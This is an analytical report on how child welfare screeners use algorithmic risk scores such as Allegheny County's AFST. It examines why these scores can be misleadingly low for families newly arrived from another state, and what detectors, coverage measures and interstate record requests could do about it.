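It isn't clear from earlier research whether screeners are more likely to rely on a score too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Complex tasks and time pressure increase automation bias, and a busy hotline has both. But most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where people try to establish something that is already true. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mainly where people forecast what others will do, which is closer to the screener's task.

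### The false zeros in Allegheny County

A fault in Allegheny County's AFST provided an accidental test of whether screeners catch scores that are too low. After the tool went live in August 2016, some of its database queries returned 0 for counts and yes-or-no features that should have had other values, so a child with three earlier referrals could appear to have none. According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the fault lasted until February 2019, and screeners did not know about it.

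For each referral, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score the screener saw with the score the same model gives with correct data. The two were usually equal or close. Some of the differences came from later changes to the records rather than the incorrect data. For example, the person named as the perpetrator on the day of the call may not be the one named later. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores about real children would be unethical, so an accident like this is a rare chance to observe how they respond.

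The data cover the 19 months before the launch and the 17 months after it. The researchers left out referrals that the county had to investigate by law, families already under investigation, and the 7.5 percent of referrals with no score. That left 27,575 child records from 11,802 referrals. The county was then using Version 1, which had one model for removal and one for another referral, and displayed the highest score from either.

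Staff responded to the tool by changing which referrals they investigated, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent. Under a mandatory rule, only a supervisor could approve closing a referral with a correct removal score of 18 or more. Staff investigated 58 percent of such referrals before the tool's launch and 71 percent afterward.

They did not simply follow the number on the screen, however. These are the results for referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15:

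| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated almost 60 of every 100 referrals with an understated score, and about 30 or more led to services. They investigated about 30 of every 100 other referrals, and only four or five led to services. If screeners had relied on the score alone, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The higher rate of services among referrals with understated scores suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. But staff also closed about 40 of every 100 of these referrals, and nobody knows how many of those families needed help.

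The pattern was similar at the bottom of the scale. Staff investigated about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the referrals whose correct scores were that low. Among referrals whose correct score put them under the mandatory rule, staff were about as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the screen showed the mandatory label.

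That finding is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58 to 71 percent. If a badly understated score made no difference to these referrals, the displayed score cannot fully explain why staff investigated more of them after the launch. Staff may have begun to read histories more carefully once the county told them how well past records predict removal, or there may have been too few badly understated scores to detect a difference.

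The results also don't show that screeners recognized the scores as wrong. The figures would be the same if screeners had read the family's records and given the score little weight. In either case, the correction depended on screeners having those records to read.

People do not always correct errors on the low side. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offenses and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones.

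### Why the newly arrived family is a harder case

The fault affected the tool's queries, but screeners could still read the correct history in their own view of the Data Warehouse. The newly arrived family's five reports and foster care placement are missing from both the tool's query results and the screeners' view.

| | Family affected by the fault | Family from another state |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | Too low | Probably too low |
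| County file | Contains the earlier reports | Nearly empty |
| Effect of rerunning the model on correct county data | The score rises | The score stays the same |

De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong only if it differs from the one the model would give with the county's correct data, so the newcomers' score counts as correct. If they score 11, they belong with the referrals that staff investigated about 30 percent of the time, not with those investigated almost 60 percent of the time. If they score near the bottom of the scale, they belong with the referrals that staff hardly ever investigated. A screener could still act on a worrying allegation, but would find no reason to act in the county's records.

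The study probably also includes few families like this one. Cheng and Chouldechova report that until December 2016 the tool could not score a referral if the county had no earlier information about the children. Because De-Arteaga and colleagues left out referrals without a score, their sample from the first four months after the launch excludes many families with empty files.

Closing the newcomers' referral might not count as automation bias, because the family's recent move may be the only available information that contradicts the score.

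### Screeners who never worked without the tool

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well, since many of the screeners they studied had learned to interpret raw records before the tool existed. They also wonder whether showing the AFST score without an explanation helped. A list of the features behind the score might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

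Cheng and Chouldechova addressed the question about newer staff. They divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior staff had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, the 16 junior staff had started after it and handled at least 300, and the other 49 were temporary staff. They examined 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018 for which they had both the displayed and the correct score.

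After adjusting for the displayed score, the allegations and other details of the referral, they found staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. Experience made no measurable difference to this increase. Among referrals that did not display the mandatory label, it was about 14 points for senior and temporary staff and 15 for junior staff.

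Junior staff followed the score slightly more closely than senior staff. Each additional point raised their chance of investigating by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior staff. They also investigated less often overall. At a score of 11, with other details equal, a junior screener was 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to investigate than a senior one. The newcomers' chances of being investigated therefore depend partly on which screener takes the call, even if both are equally good at correcting errors.

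These results do not show what would happen in an office where nobody remembered working without the tool, because the junior staff worked alongside senior colleagues. Kawakami and colleagues, who later visited the same office, found that screeners sat close together and often discussed surprising scores. Three of the four supervisors they interviewed had done the job before the AFST existed.

The false zeros also made the staff's decisions look racially biased. At the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that named a Black child than one that named only white children. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for which scores were too high or too low, the gap shrank to 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The displayed scores for white children had more often been too high. An auditor who did not know about the fault could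 have mistaken some of the staff's corrections for bias. Similarly, a screener who sensibly investigates newcomers with low scores may look inconsistent to a manager who compares decisions only with scores.

### What Allegheny's staff make of a low score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the launch. One case they describe resembles that of the newly arrived family. The tool gave a low score, but staff investigated because the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The AFST had no information about the visit.

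In that case, as with a recent move, the county's records lacked the decisive fact. The caller mentioned it because the relative was the reason for concern. A teacher who reports two hungry children, however, may not think to mention that they enrolled last month, and may not know about the earlier reports.

Most of the disagreements staff described were about high scores. One screener attributed a high score to the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Others discounted scores that seemed to reflect parents repeatedly reporting each other during a custody dispute. Staff can consider whether an old record still matters, but they have much less to question when the file is empty.

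Many screeners also knew little about how the tool worked, because the county had withheld details to keep them from adjusting their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff had learned what they could by guessing scores, comparing notes and running the tool with and without a particular family member. Some wondered whether it used county databases that they could not easily open. This could hurt newcomer families, because a screener who thinks the tool has searched more widely may find a low score reassuring even when the tool had no more information than the file.

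Staff felt pressure to investigate families with high scores. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk rule, and some staff admitted to investigating against their own judgment. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". This pressure does not directly discourage staff from investigating families with low scores, but it could do so indirectly because the extra investigations take up investigators' time. Kawakami and colleagues watched one supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 partly to avoid adding to caseworkers' workloads.

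The interviews probably understate the tool's influence. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from closing a referral to investigating it because of a score that was high but not high enough to trigger the mandatory rule. Another screener admitted to following the tool more when in a hurry.

Staff generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range, such as those between 10 and 14, because they did not know what to do with them. If the newly arrived family's score were displayed as an 11, it might therefore have little effect. But under the April 2024 rules, when children of these ages score an 11, the screener sees the low-risk message instead of the number. That message recommends closing the referral, and screeners may take more notice of it than they would of the score.

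### Recorded discussions in Colorado

Recordings of decisions avoid some of the problems with interviews. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided what to do about 207 referrals. As part of a larger randomized trial, the county gave only some of the teams access to its new risk score. The score had the same scale and predicted the same outcome as Allegheny's, but it used only past child welfare and public benefits records, not information about the current allegation.

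The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. They reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. The teams with access to the score looked at it only after that. This procedure encourages people to form their own view first, which should protect them from automation bias.

Review by screeners does less to protect a family with an empty file, because the team will probably expect a low score. Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own view, and found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. One team that had decided to close a referral remarked that the low score "makes sense".

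When a score differed from their view, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision. One team thought a score of 1 was lower than the report suggested and gave the explanation that "there's probably no history". Several caseworkers argued that the tool's reliance on past records could make scores artificially low for families without any. One caseworker, discussing a child injured in an altercation with their mother, speculated that the score would have been 1 without earlier records.

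These caseworkers realized that an empty record produces a low score even if the child is in danger now. In the quoted discussions, however, nobody asks whether a record is empty because nothing happened or because something happened elsewhere. Some caseworkers also misunderstood which records the tool used. One explained a low score by saying that the parent's history contained only a drunk-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

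Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In both, the team had planned to close the referral but sought further inquiry after seeing the score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other. No team dropped a planned investigation because of a low score.

They also found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. For a score ten points higher, the margin of error runs from a 60 percent reduction in the odds of investigation to an 80 percent increase. The larger trial was a better test because it compared teams with and without access to the scores. According to Eiermann and colleagues, it found that access made staff slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

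The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when staff had little experience with it and knew researchers were watching. Eiermann and colleagues caution that staff might respond differently in offices with less time for discussion or more pressure to follow the score.

### A county where only morning teams saw the score

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that low scores had more influence. The study covers a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data include about 130,000 child-referral pairs from October 2020 to September 2023. Vaithianathan helped develop the AFST.

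They conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk referrals but no more likely to investigate high-risk ones. In their most fully adjusted comparison, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate referrals labeled low or medium risk. The difference was less than 2 points for those labeled very low risk. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the tool more often, perhaps because staff had learned to anticipate the scores or had stopped caring about them.

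Teams could choose whether to consult the score, so this comparison may partly reflect which referrals prompted them to do so. Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals for which the score was available, used or not, with those for which it wasn't. In that comparison, investigations fell by only about 4 points in the low and very low categories, and the estimate for very-low-risk referrals is also consistent with no effect. Investigations of high-risk referrals rose by about 5 points, which does not fit the paper's main conclusion.

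The paper also contradicts itself about its method. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. But in their discussion of limitations, Haim and Vaithianathan write that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible, because they could not separate morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. The lack of an earlier comparison is a serious problem because, if morning teams had always investigated more, comparing only these later rates would confuse the effect of the score with the effect of the time of day. According to one sentence in the results, the tool also increased investigations of low-risk referrals, which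 contradicts the abstract and the regression estimates.

The study is therefore only suggestive, but the effect it describes would matter for newcomers. Haim and Vaithianathan treat the drop in low-risk investigations mainly as a reduction in false positives, or investigations of families whose children are not at risk. The drop is an improvement only when the low scores are accurate. Suppose 100 newly arrived families have misleadingly low scores, and staff respond to these scores as they do to others. A reduction of 4 to 9 percentage points would mean four to nine fewer investigations than without the tool. Staff would also close many of the other referrals, but because the file is empty or the allegation is mild, not because of the score.

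### How much influence low scores have

The studies agree that child welfare staff do not follow scores blindly. In Allegheny County they used the family's records and the details of the call, and in Douglas County they usually kept to the decision they had already reached. They also paid more attention to extreme scores than to middling ones. This is not outright algorithm aversion, since Allegheny's decisions shifted toward the scores after the tool launched and the Colorado teams did not resist using it.

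The evidence on low scores is less consistent. In Colorado, high scores had a little influence, but low scores had no visible effect. High scores also seem to have mattered more than low scores under Version 2 in Allegheny. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, a Stanford evaluation (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), found that the chance of investigation for neglect-type referrals rose by about 2 percentage points, with the vast majority of the increase coming from referrals under the high-risk protocol. Policy changes and the pandemic also complicate this result. Only the western county's results point mainly to low scores, and they come from the weakest design of the three.

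A plausible explanation for Allegheny's pattern is that supervisors had to justify closing a high-risk referral, while the default for low-risk referrals was not enforced in a comparable way. If staff can investigate a low-scoring family without having to explain why, a falsely low score does less damage.

That protection could weaken if agencies try to give their tools more influence. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume that every high-risk referral will be investigated unless the team gives reasons for an override. This would not directly harm a family whose score is too low. But if a matching rule required staff to justify investigating low-scoring referrals, a screener would have to argue for investigating the newcomers without any local history to cite. The screener would have to rely on what the teacher said and on the answers to any questions about where the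 family had lived before.

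## Withholding a score, flagging unfamiliar cases and obtaining the records

Allegheny County already withholds some scores. When the AFST has only demographic details for everyone on a referral, it shows no score, and staff assess the referral as they did before the tool existed. About 10 percent of incoming referrals had no score in April 2017, according to the county's Department of Human Services.

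If the newly arrived mother and her two children live on their own and have used no county service, their referral will probably go unscored, but not if they are staying with the sister who once had county-funded counseling, because a record for anyone on the referral counts. Larger households are therefore less likely to go unscored. Suppose the county had nothing but demographic details for 30 percent of the people named in referrals, and that each person's chance of being in that group were independent of the others'. A referral naming two people would go unscored 9 percent of the time, and one naming five people only 0.2 percent of the time. Members of a real household are more alike than this assumes, but household size would still matter.

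The county could instead require records for the child or a parent. The sister's counseling would no longer count, but a single visit by the mother to a publicly funded clinic last week might be enough. This stricter rule would also withhold scores when the only person with a local record is a parent's new partner, whose record may be the most useful information the county has. Neither rule accounts for how much of a family's past the records cover.

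### What happened to unscored referrals

The county has published results for December 2016 to November 2018, most of the time that Version 1 was in use.

| Score category | Share investigated | Share of investigated referrals accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
| All referrals | 41% | 39% |

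Staff investigated unscored referrals less often than any other group, and a smaller share of those investigations led to services. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the referrals that staff closed, so these figures do not establish that unscored families needed less help or that staff were right to pass over most of them.

Of every 100 unscored referrals, staff investigated 23, and about 7 led to services. If staff had investigated the other 77, the number leading to services could have been anywhere from about 7 to 84. The same calculation for low-scoring referrals gives a range of 11 to 80. These ranges overlap almost completely, so either group could have had the greater need.

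The 29 percent acceptance rate is also an average over the referrals that worried staff most. Judging whether staff closed too many would require the rate among referrals they came close to investigating. Investigators may be more willing to accept a family whose file shows earlier trouble, which would lower the rate for families without a file, whatever their needs. And the county does not separate newcomers from lifelong residents who had never used its services.

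Still, nearly three in ten of the unscored families that staff investigated went on to receive services, so the lack of a local record did not guarantee that a family was safe. Withholding the score also did not lead staff to investigate more often. The allegations may have been milder, or staff may have found the empty file reassuring.

### How detectors of unfamiliar cases work

An agency could also withhold or flag scores for cases unlike the training data. Most models don't warn users about these cases, and *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* notes that a prediction can look routine even when the data hardly support it. A separate calculation, called a detector, measures how unfamiliar each case is, and the agency flags every case above a cutoff it chooses.

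One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*, between a case and the average training case:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of the case's features and *μ* is the list of their averages in the training data. The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to departures from the averages that break a usual pattern.

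An invented example has two features, the length of the alleged perpetrator's record and the length of the children's records. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because everyone in a troubled family usually has a long record.

| Household | Perpetrator's record | Children's records | Distance *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived mother and children | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
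| Local family, long records for everyone | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Local man with a record, children from Ohio | 2 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

The detector flags the household from Ohio because a long record for the man rarely occurs with short records for the children. It rates the newly arrived family as the most ordinary of the three.

Other detectors use different measures of unfamiliarity. A nearest-neighbor detector measures the distance to the most similar training cases, such as the closest ten. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbors. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild records, and it makes larger errors when rebuilding unfamiliar ones. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits it takes to separate a case from the rest, with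 unusual cases needing fewer splits.

None of these methods flags an empty record that thousands of other families share. If 2,000 referrals have identical features, the distance from any of them to its ten nearest neighbors is zero. No number of splits can separate identical records, and an autoencoder trained on many such records reconstructs them with little error. The 100 newcomers and 1,900 residents in the earlier invented example therefore get the same result, so the agency must flag all 2,000 or none.

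Real newcomers may differ from residents in a few features, such as a missing birth record. A detector might flag them because of that gap, but it would also flag a child born in Ohio who has lived in Pittsburgh for ten years.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show the same limit with images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether a detector using the network's internal features could recognize dogs as unfamiliar. Given one image of a dog and one from a familiar class, the detector, which used Mahalanobis distance, ranked the dog as less familiar only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The problem is worse with empty records, because the data themselves lack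 the distinguishing facts.

### How well detectors do on medical records

Nobody appears to have published a test of such detectors on child welfare referrals. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) warned that many existing methods failed on patient records.

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), the fullest comparison, tested 24 detectors on two large collections of American intensive care records. When patients came from a collection the detectors hadn't been trained on, the best detectors ranked them as more unusual than familiar patients almost every time. They did much worse when the unfamiliar patients came from the same collection. Detectors trained on patients over 70 ranked younger patients as more unusual at most 57 percent of the time. The best figure was 61 percent for patients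 of other ethnic groups and about 80 percent for patients first admitted to a different type of unit.

Some detectors that relied on the model's confidence did far worse than guessing. One ranked the unfamiliar patient as more unusual than the familiar one only 13 percent of the time, because the network's confidence was higher for patients from the other collection than for those from its own.

The researchers excluded patients with missing values in the features they used, so their comparison did not test how detectors handle missing histories. *MacrOData*, a much larger benchmark by Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), has a similar gap. It ranked 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets, about two thirds of them real. OutFormer, a foundation model trained in advance to find outliers, had the best average rank, while isolation forests, a popular default, came twelfth. But the team removed every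 row with a missing value from the datasets they took from a huge archive of tables. They also dropped real datasets in which a classifier trained on the correct answers could not separate the unusual cases from the normal ones. That is sensible when comparing detectors, but it leaves out the kind of problem posed by newcomers with ordinary empty records, who cannot be separated from normal cases either.

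Detectors can also mistake a new person for a new kind of case. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could accept familiar types of case from new sources, such as a new seller listing an ordinary product, while rejecting unfamiliar types. On six tasks, all eight detectors ranked 5 to 16 fewer pairs per hundred correctly when the familiar types came from new sources. The loss was smallest for isolation forests.

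Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by temporarily removing known sources from the data and measuring how strange they then looked. Averaged over 14 tables, their method ranked 82 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 74 percent for a tuned nearest-neighbor detector. The unfamiliar types in their tests were categories absent from the training data, and predicting whether a court will remove a child involves no direct equivalent. But a county faces the same risk of false alarms because it continually receives referrals about families it has never dealt with. Testing a detector on families that also appear in the training data will probably overstate its performance.

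Detectors are more useful when the unfamiliarity is visible in the inputs. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes training a detector for each hospital to measure how much its patients differed from those at other hospitals. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) used data on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals to predict death within 30 days of a heart valve procedure. They trained each model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, using an autoencoder to identify unfamiliar patients. Prediction errors were markedly larger for these patients at every hospital. At one hospital, the error rose sharply only among the most unfamiliar tenth. The researchers suggest that the hospitals that supplied the data could still use that model if a detector withheld predictions for such patients.

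The error may be larger partly because the patients were sicker. The study measured average squared error, which is about 0.03 for a group with a 3 percent risk of death and 0.09 for a group with a 10 percent risk, even when every predicted risk is correct. The researchers also filled in missing values with statistical estimates, so this study, too, provides little evidence about absent histories.

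A detector might therefore help with the household from Ohio, but for the newly arrived mother and her children, an agency needs information that the existing features don't contain.

### Recording how much of the past the data cover

The simplest addition is the date a family arrived in the county. The tool could then calculate record coverage for each feature, which is the share of the feature's time period that the person spent in the county. The 11-year-old arrived about 30 days ago, so the county's records could cover 8 percent of the past 365 days for referrals and 5 percent of the past 548 days for placements. Both figures are 100 percent for a lifelong resident, leaving aside deleted records.

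The AFST's nearest equivalent shows only whether the county created an ID for a child before the referral. The age of the ID in days would help separate newcomers from long-standing clients, but not from residents who had never used a service. Vaithianathan and colleagues list no feature that gives an arrival date, so screeners would probably have to ask for it. The county's housing staff already establish whether a client arrived within the past 90 days.

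If the tool had a newcomer's arrival date, it could turn on a missing-data indicator for their earlier referrals instead of entering 0. In a model like Version 2, the developers should define the indicator narrowly, such as "no referrals on file and less than a year in the county". An indicator for recent arrival alone would add the same amount for a newcomer with an empty record as for one who already had three local referrals.

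Estimating the indicator's weight well would take years. The county received 11,751 neglect-type referrals in 2017. If 2 percent concerned newcomers (an invented figure), there would be about 235 such referrals a year. At the average investigation rate, staff would investigate about 97 of them, and the developers would wait another two years to learn which children a court had removed. If the true removal rate were 20 percent, one year of cases would narrow the estimate only to between about 12 and 28 percent.

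Even a perfect estimate of newcomers' risk would be an average across the group. Suppose half of them have a serious history elsewhere and a 35 percent risk, while the other half have none and a 5 percent risk. The model would give all of them 20 percent, which is too low for the first half and four times the actual risk for the second. A family that had moved for a job would get a higher score just for moving. Immigrants and military families might be affected most.

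The county could avoid this by leaving the score unchanged and showing beside it how many months the county's records cover. A screener who sees that they cover one of the past 24 months has a reason to ask about the other 23. The studies of screeners in Allegheny and Douglas counties did not test such a display, so it is unclear how many screeners would act on it.

### Prediction intervals and deferral

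Giving the screener a standard confidence interval instead of a single score would not warn them about an empty record. In the earlier example, courts removed children in 115 of the 2,000 cases with empty records, so the estimated risk is 5.75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.7 to 6.8 percent. The newcomers' true risk is 20 percent, far outside that interval. The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of cases, so more cases of the same kind would make it even narrower.

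Such an interval is more informative for rare combinations. If only ten training families resembled the household from Ohio, and courts removed children from three of them, the interval would run from about 7 to 65 percent, and a screener would have good reason to give that estimate little weight.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes for each case, chosen so that the sets contain the true outcome at least, say, 90 percent of the time. This guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as those used to calibrate the method, and it applies to the average over all cases. If the method predicts "no removal" for every empty record in the example, it is right for 95 percent of residents and 80 percent of newcomers, or 94.25 percent overall, which is above the 90 percent target. A version of the method gives the guarantee separately for each group, but the agency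 would first have to identify the newcomers.

A more useful range would show how much the score depends on the missing records. The developers could calculate one score assuming that nothing happened before the move, and another assuming a serious but plausible history. Under the Danish formula, the 8-year-old scored 5 with local records only and 8 with the missing reports. A screener who saw "between 5 and 8, depending on earlier records" would know to look for those records. However, staff might come to read the upper figure as the family's real score, even though it depends on an assumed history.

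Some models defer difficult cases to a person. A common rule is to defer when the probability of the model's most likely answer falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, a case with an estimated 5.75 percent risk of removal would stay with the model, because "no removal" has a probability of 94.25 percent. More elaborate methods use past decisions to learn which cases people tend to judge more accurately than the model. They would still treat families with identical inputs the same way, so they could not send newcomers to a person without also sending the residents whose inputs match theirs.

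In Allegheny, a person already makes the decision, so deferring to one would mean hiding the score and turning off the low-risk default. The county would have to do this on the basis of a fact, such as a family's arrival within the past two years. Staff investigated only 23 percent of referrals that had no score, so hiding the score may not lead them to investigate. Hiding a falsely low score would remove one source of false reassurance, but the screener would still have no records of the family's history.

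### Requesting records from another state

To complete the file, someone has to contact the state where the family used to live. The law generally allows that state to share its records. The federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act requires states that accept its grants to disclose confidential records to other government agencies that need them to protect children.

The federal Adam Walsh Act of 2006 requires child welfare agencies to check prospective foster and adoptive parents and the other adults in their homes. The agency must request a search of the child abuse registry, if there is one, in every state where these adults have lived in the past five years, and those states must comply. Federal law has no equivalent requirement to search registries in states where a family reported to a hotline used to live.

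A registry search might also miss most of the relevant history, because registries mainly list people whom an agency has found responsible for maltreatment. If investigators did not confirm any of the five earlier reports, the mother's name may not appear. The older child's time in foster care would normally be recorded in the agency's case files rather than the registry. The screener should therefore ask the other agency for its history with the family, giving full names, earlier names and dates of birth to reduce the risk of a mismatch.

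There seems to be no national figure for how long the answer takes. Neither of these laws sets a deadline, and HHS found that the process was often slow. For comparison, federal law allows up to 45 days for background checks on child care workers, which include searches of registries in other states. A phone call between agencies can be much faster than a written request if someone is available to search the files and willing to share the results. Allegheny's screeners typically spend 30 to 60 minutes processing a referral, so answers would often arrive after the decision.

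If staff investigate, the investigator has up to 60 days and can request the records during that time. If the allegation alone does not justify a visit, staff could close the referral, request the records anyway and reconsider when the answer arrives. That would leave the children without protection in the meantime, but it would spare many families an unnecessary investigation. At the invented rate of 235 newcomer referrals a year, staff would send about one request per working day.

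The answer would not change the AFST score, because the tool uses only the county's own data and screeners cannot alter a score by hand, though they can report one that looks wrong. Screeners would also have to get used to searching beyond the tool. In a survey in early 2017, more than 60 percent said they rarely or never made an additional search when a score was high. Some explained that the score already used the same data, which is a reasonable explanation for a lifelong resident but not for a family that arrived last month.

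Federal law requires states to use an electronic system by October 2027 for placing children with foster families or relatives across state lines. The system carries the files for those placements but does not let hotline staff search another state's reports. Allowing such searches would require new rules about who could search, for whom and on what grounds.

### Objections to wider linkage

Critics who object to the data already in these models have even more reason to object to linking those data nationally. A family that agencies watched closely in one state would carry its long record to the next, where it could raise the family's score and lead to another investigation. The record might also include unconfirmed accusations.

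One reply is that residents already face this treatment, so a family should not escape it by moving. In New Zealand's experiment, backdated family links improved predictions at first reports, which also suggests that better linkage can reveal real risks. But an agency could also make its treatment of newcomers and residents fair by using less of the data it holds about residents.

States protect families by deleting old reports, and linkage could also undo that protection. Two of the five reports about the newly arrived family are more than a year old. If they were unfounded and had been made in Pennsylvania, the state would delete them after about 16 months, but the other state might keep them for much longer. The county could apply Pennsylvania's time limits to the records it receives, so that newcomers and residents have equal protection.

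Linking records across states can also produce false matches. In the federal study of interstate perpetrators, a large share of the apparent matches may have paired different people. A caseworker who calls about one family can check a date of birth or a child's name, but an automatic link might let a stranger's record affect the family's score. States also define maltreatment differently and require different amounts of evidence, so a finding confirmed in one state might not have been confirmed in another, and a model that simply counted confirmed findings would ignore the difference.

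Some families have good reasons to keep their whereabouts private. A mother who left a violent partner may fear that an inquiry to her old state will reveal where she has gone. The agency can leave her new address out of the request and ask the other state not to contact relatives.

These objections are much stronger against permanent links between databases than against a request about one family after someone has reported a concern. A caseworker can weigh the reply, and the mother can give her side. The reply may help her if it shows that the earlier reports were unfounded or that the family completed the services it was offered. But the other state can send only what it recorded and kept. If it deletes unfounded reports, as Pennsylvania does, some of the family's history may already be gone.

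## Why accuracy checks miss the failure and what monitoring can catch

The usual tests of a risk model are unlikely to show that its scores are misleading for newcomers, and an agency that doesn't know this has little reason to record arrival dates or call other states. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested Version 2 of the AFST on 13,577 records that they had not used to fit the model, but these came from the same county databases as the training records. If those databases held nothing about the years families had spent in Ohio, that history was missing from both the training and the test records.

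When the model gives a newly arrived child in the test set a low score and a court later removes the child from home, the test counts an error. But there are few such cases, and the data doesn't identify these children as newcomers, so the test can't separate these errors from the rest.

### What an AUC of 76 percent measures

The developers' main measure of accuracy was the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of removed children who score above it against the share of other children who do. The area under this curve equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen removed child above a randomly chosen child who stayed at home, with ties counting as half:

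AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ × P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

Here *S*₁ is the removed child's score and *S*₀ is the other child's. The 95 percent confidence interval for Version 2's 76 percent is 74.8 to 77.1 percent.

Among the 2,000 invented referrals with an empty record, every pair is a tie, so the AUC within that group is exactly 50 percent. The overall figure would hardly reflect this. The test set probably contained about 2,500 removed children. Suppose 50 of them were newcomers, and the model ranked each one above only 20 percent of the children who stayed at home, instead of the usual 76 percent. The overall AUC would be lower by

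(50 / 2,500) × 56 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

which is about the size of the margin of error. Newcomers with no history anywhere would offset part of even that loss, because their low scores are correct. The developers also had no test with complete histories to compare against, so they could not have seen the difference.

Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for Black children (74.4 percent) and other children (77.4 percent), which was possible because the data include race. FREOPP also advises states to test their models across demographic groups. Newcomers can belong to any of these groups, so a model could pass such tests and the agency still wouldn't know how it performs on newly arrived families.

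More careful handling of the test data fixed other mistakes, but it would not solve the problem of missing histories. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a second mistake in the original test of Version 1, besides the split siblings. The developers had chosen the model's 71 features using all the data, including the test cases. They reported an AUC of 77 to 78 percent for predicting removal, which the county later revised to 70 percent. The developers found these mistakes only after the tool was in use. They have since kept each child and each referral on one side of the split, and have also tested the model on the most recent year of data. Testing on a later year can show that a model is going out of date, but that year's records have the same gaps.

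### Outcomes the county never sees

Because of selective labels, the 76 percent is also based on only the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which staff investigated. Yet screeners use the tool to decide which referrals to investigate. If staff closed a newcomer's referral without investigating, the test leaves out that family, whatever happened to the children.

Some closed referrals do yield an outcome later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that 53 percent of children whose referrals staff closed were referred again within two years, and staff investigated some of those new referrals. In preliminary analyses, the models still performed well on closed referrals that led to an investigation soon after, although the researchers wrote that the full set of referrals needed considerably more work. But this check covers only families about whom somebody called again. A newly arrived family may have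 fewer neighbors and relatives who know it well enough to call, and a family that has left the county will not appear in its data again.

Researchers who study bail decisions can get around selective labels when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. The outcomes of people a lenient judge releases then show what would have happened to similar people a strict judge jailed. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this method does not apply in Allegheny County, where screeners and supervisors share a workplace and influence one another's decisions.

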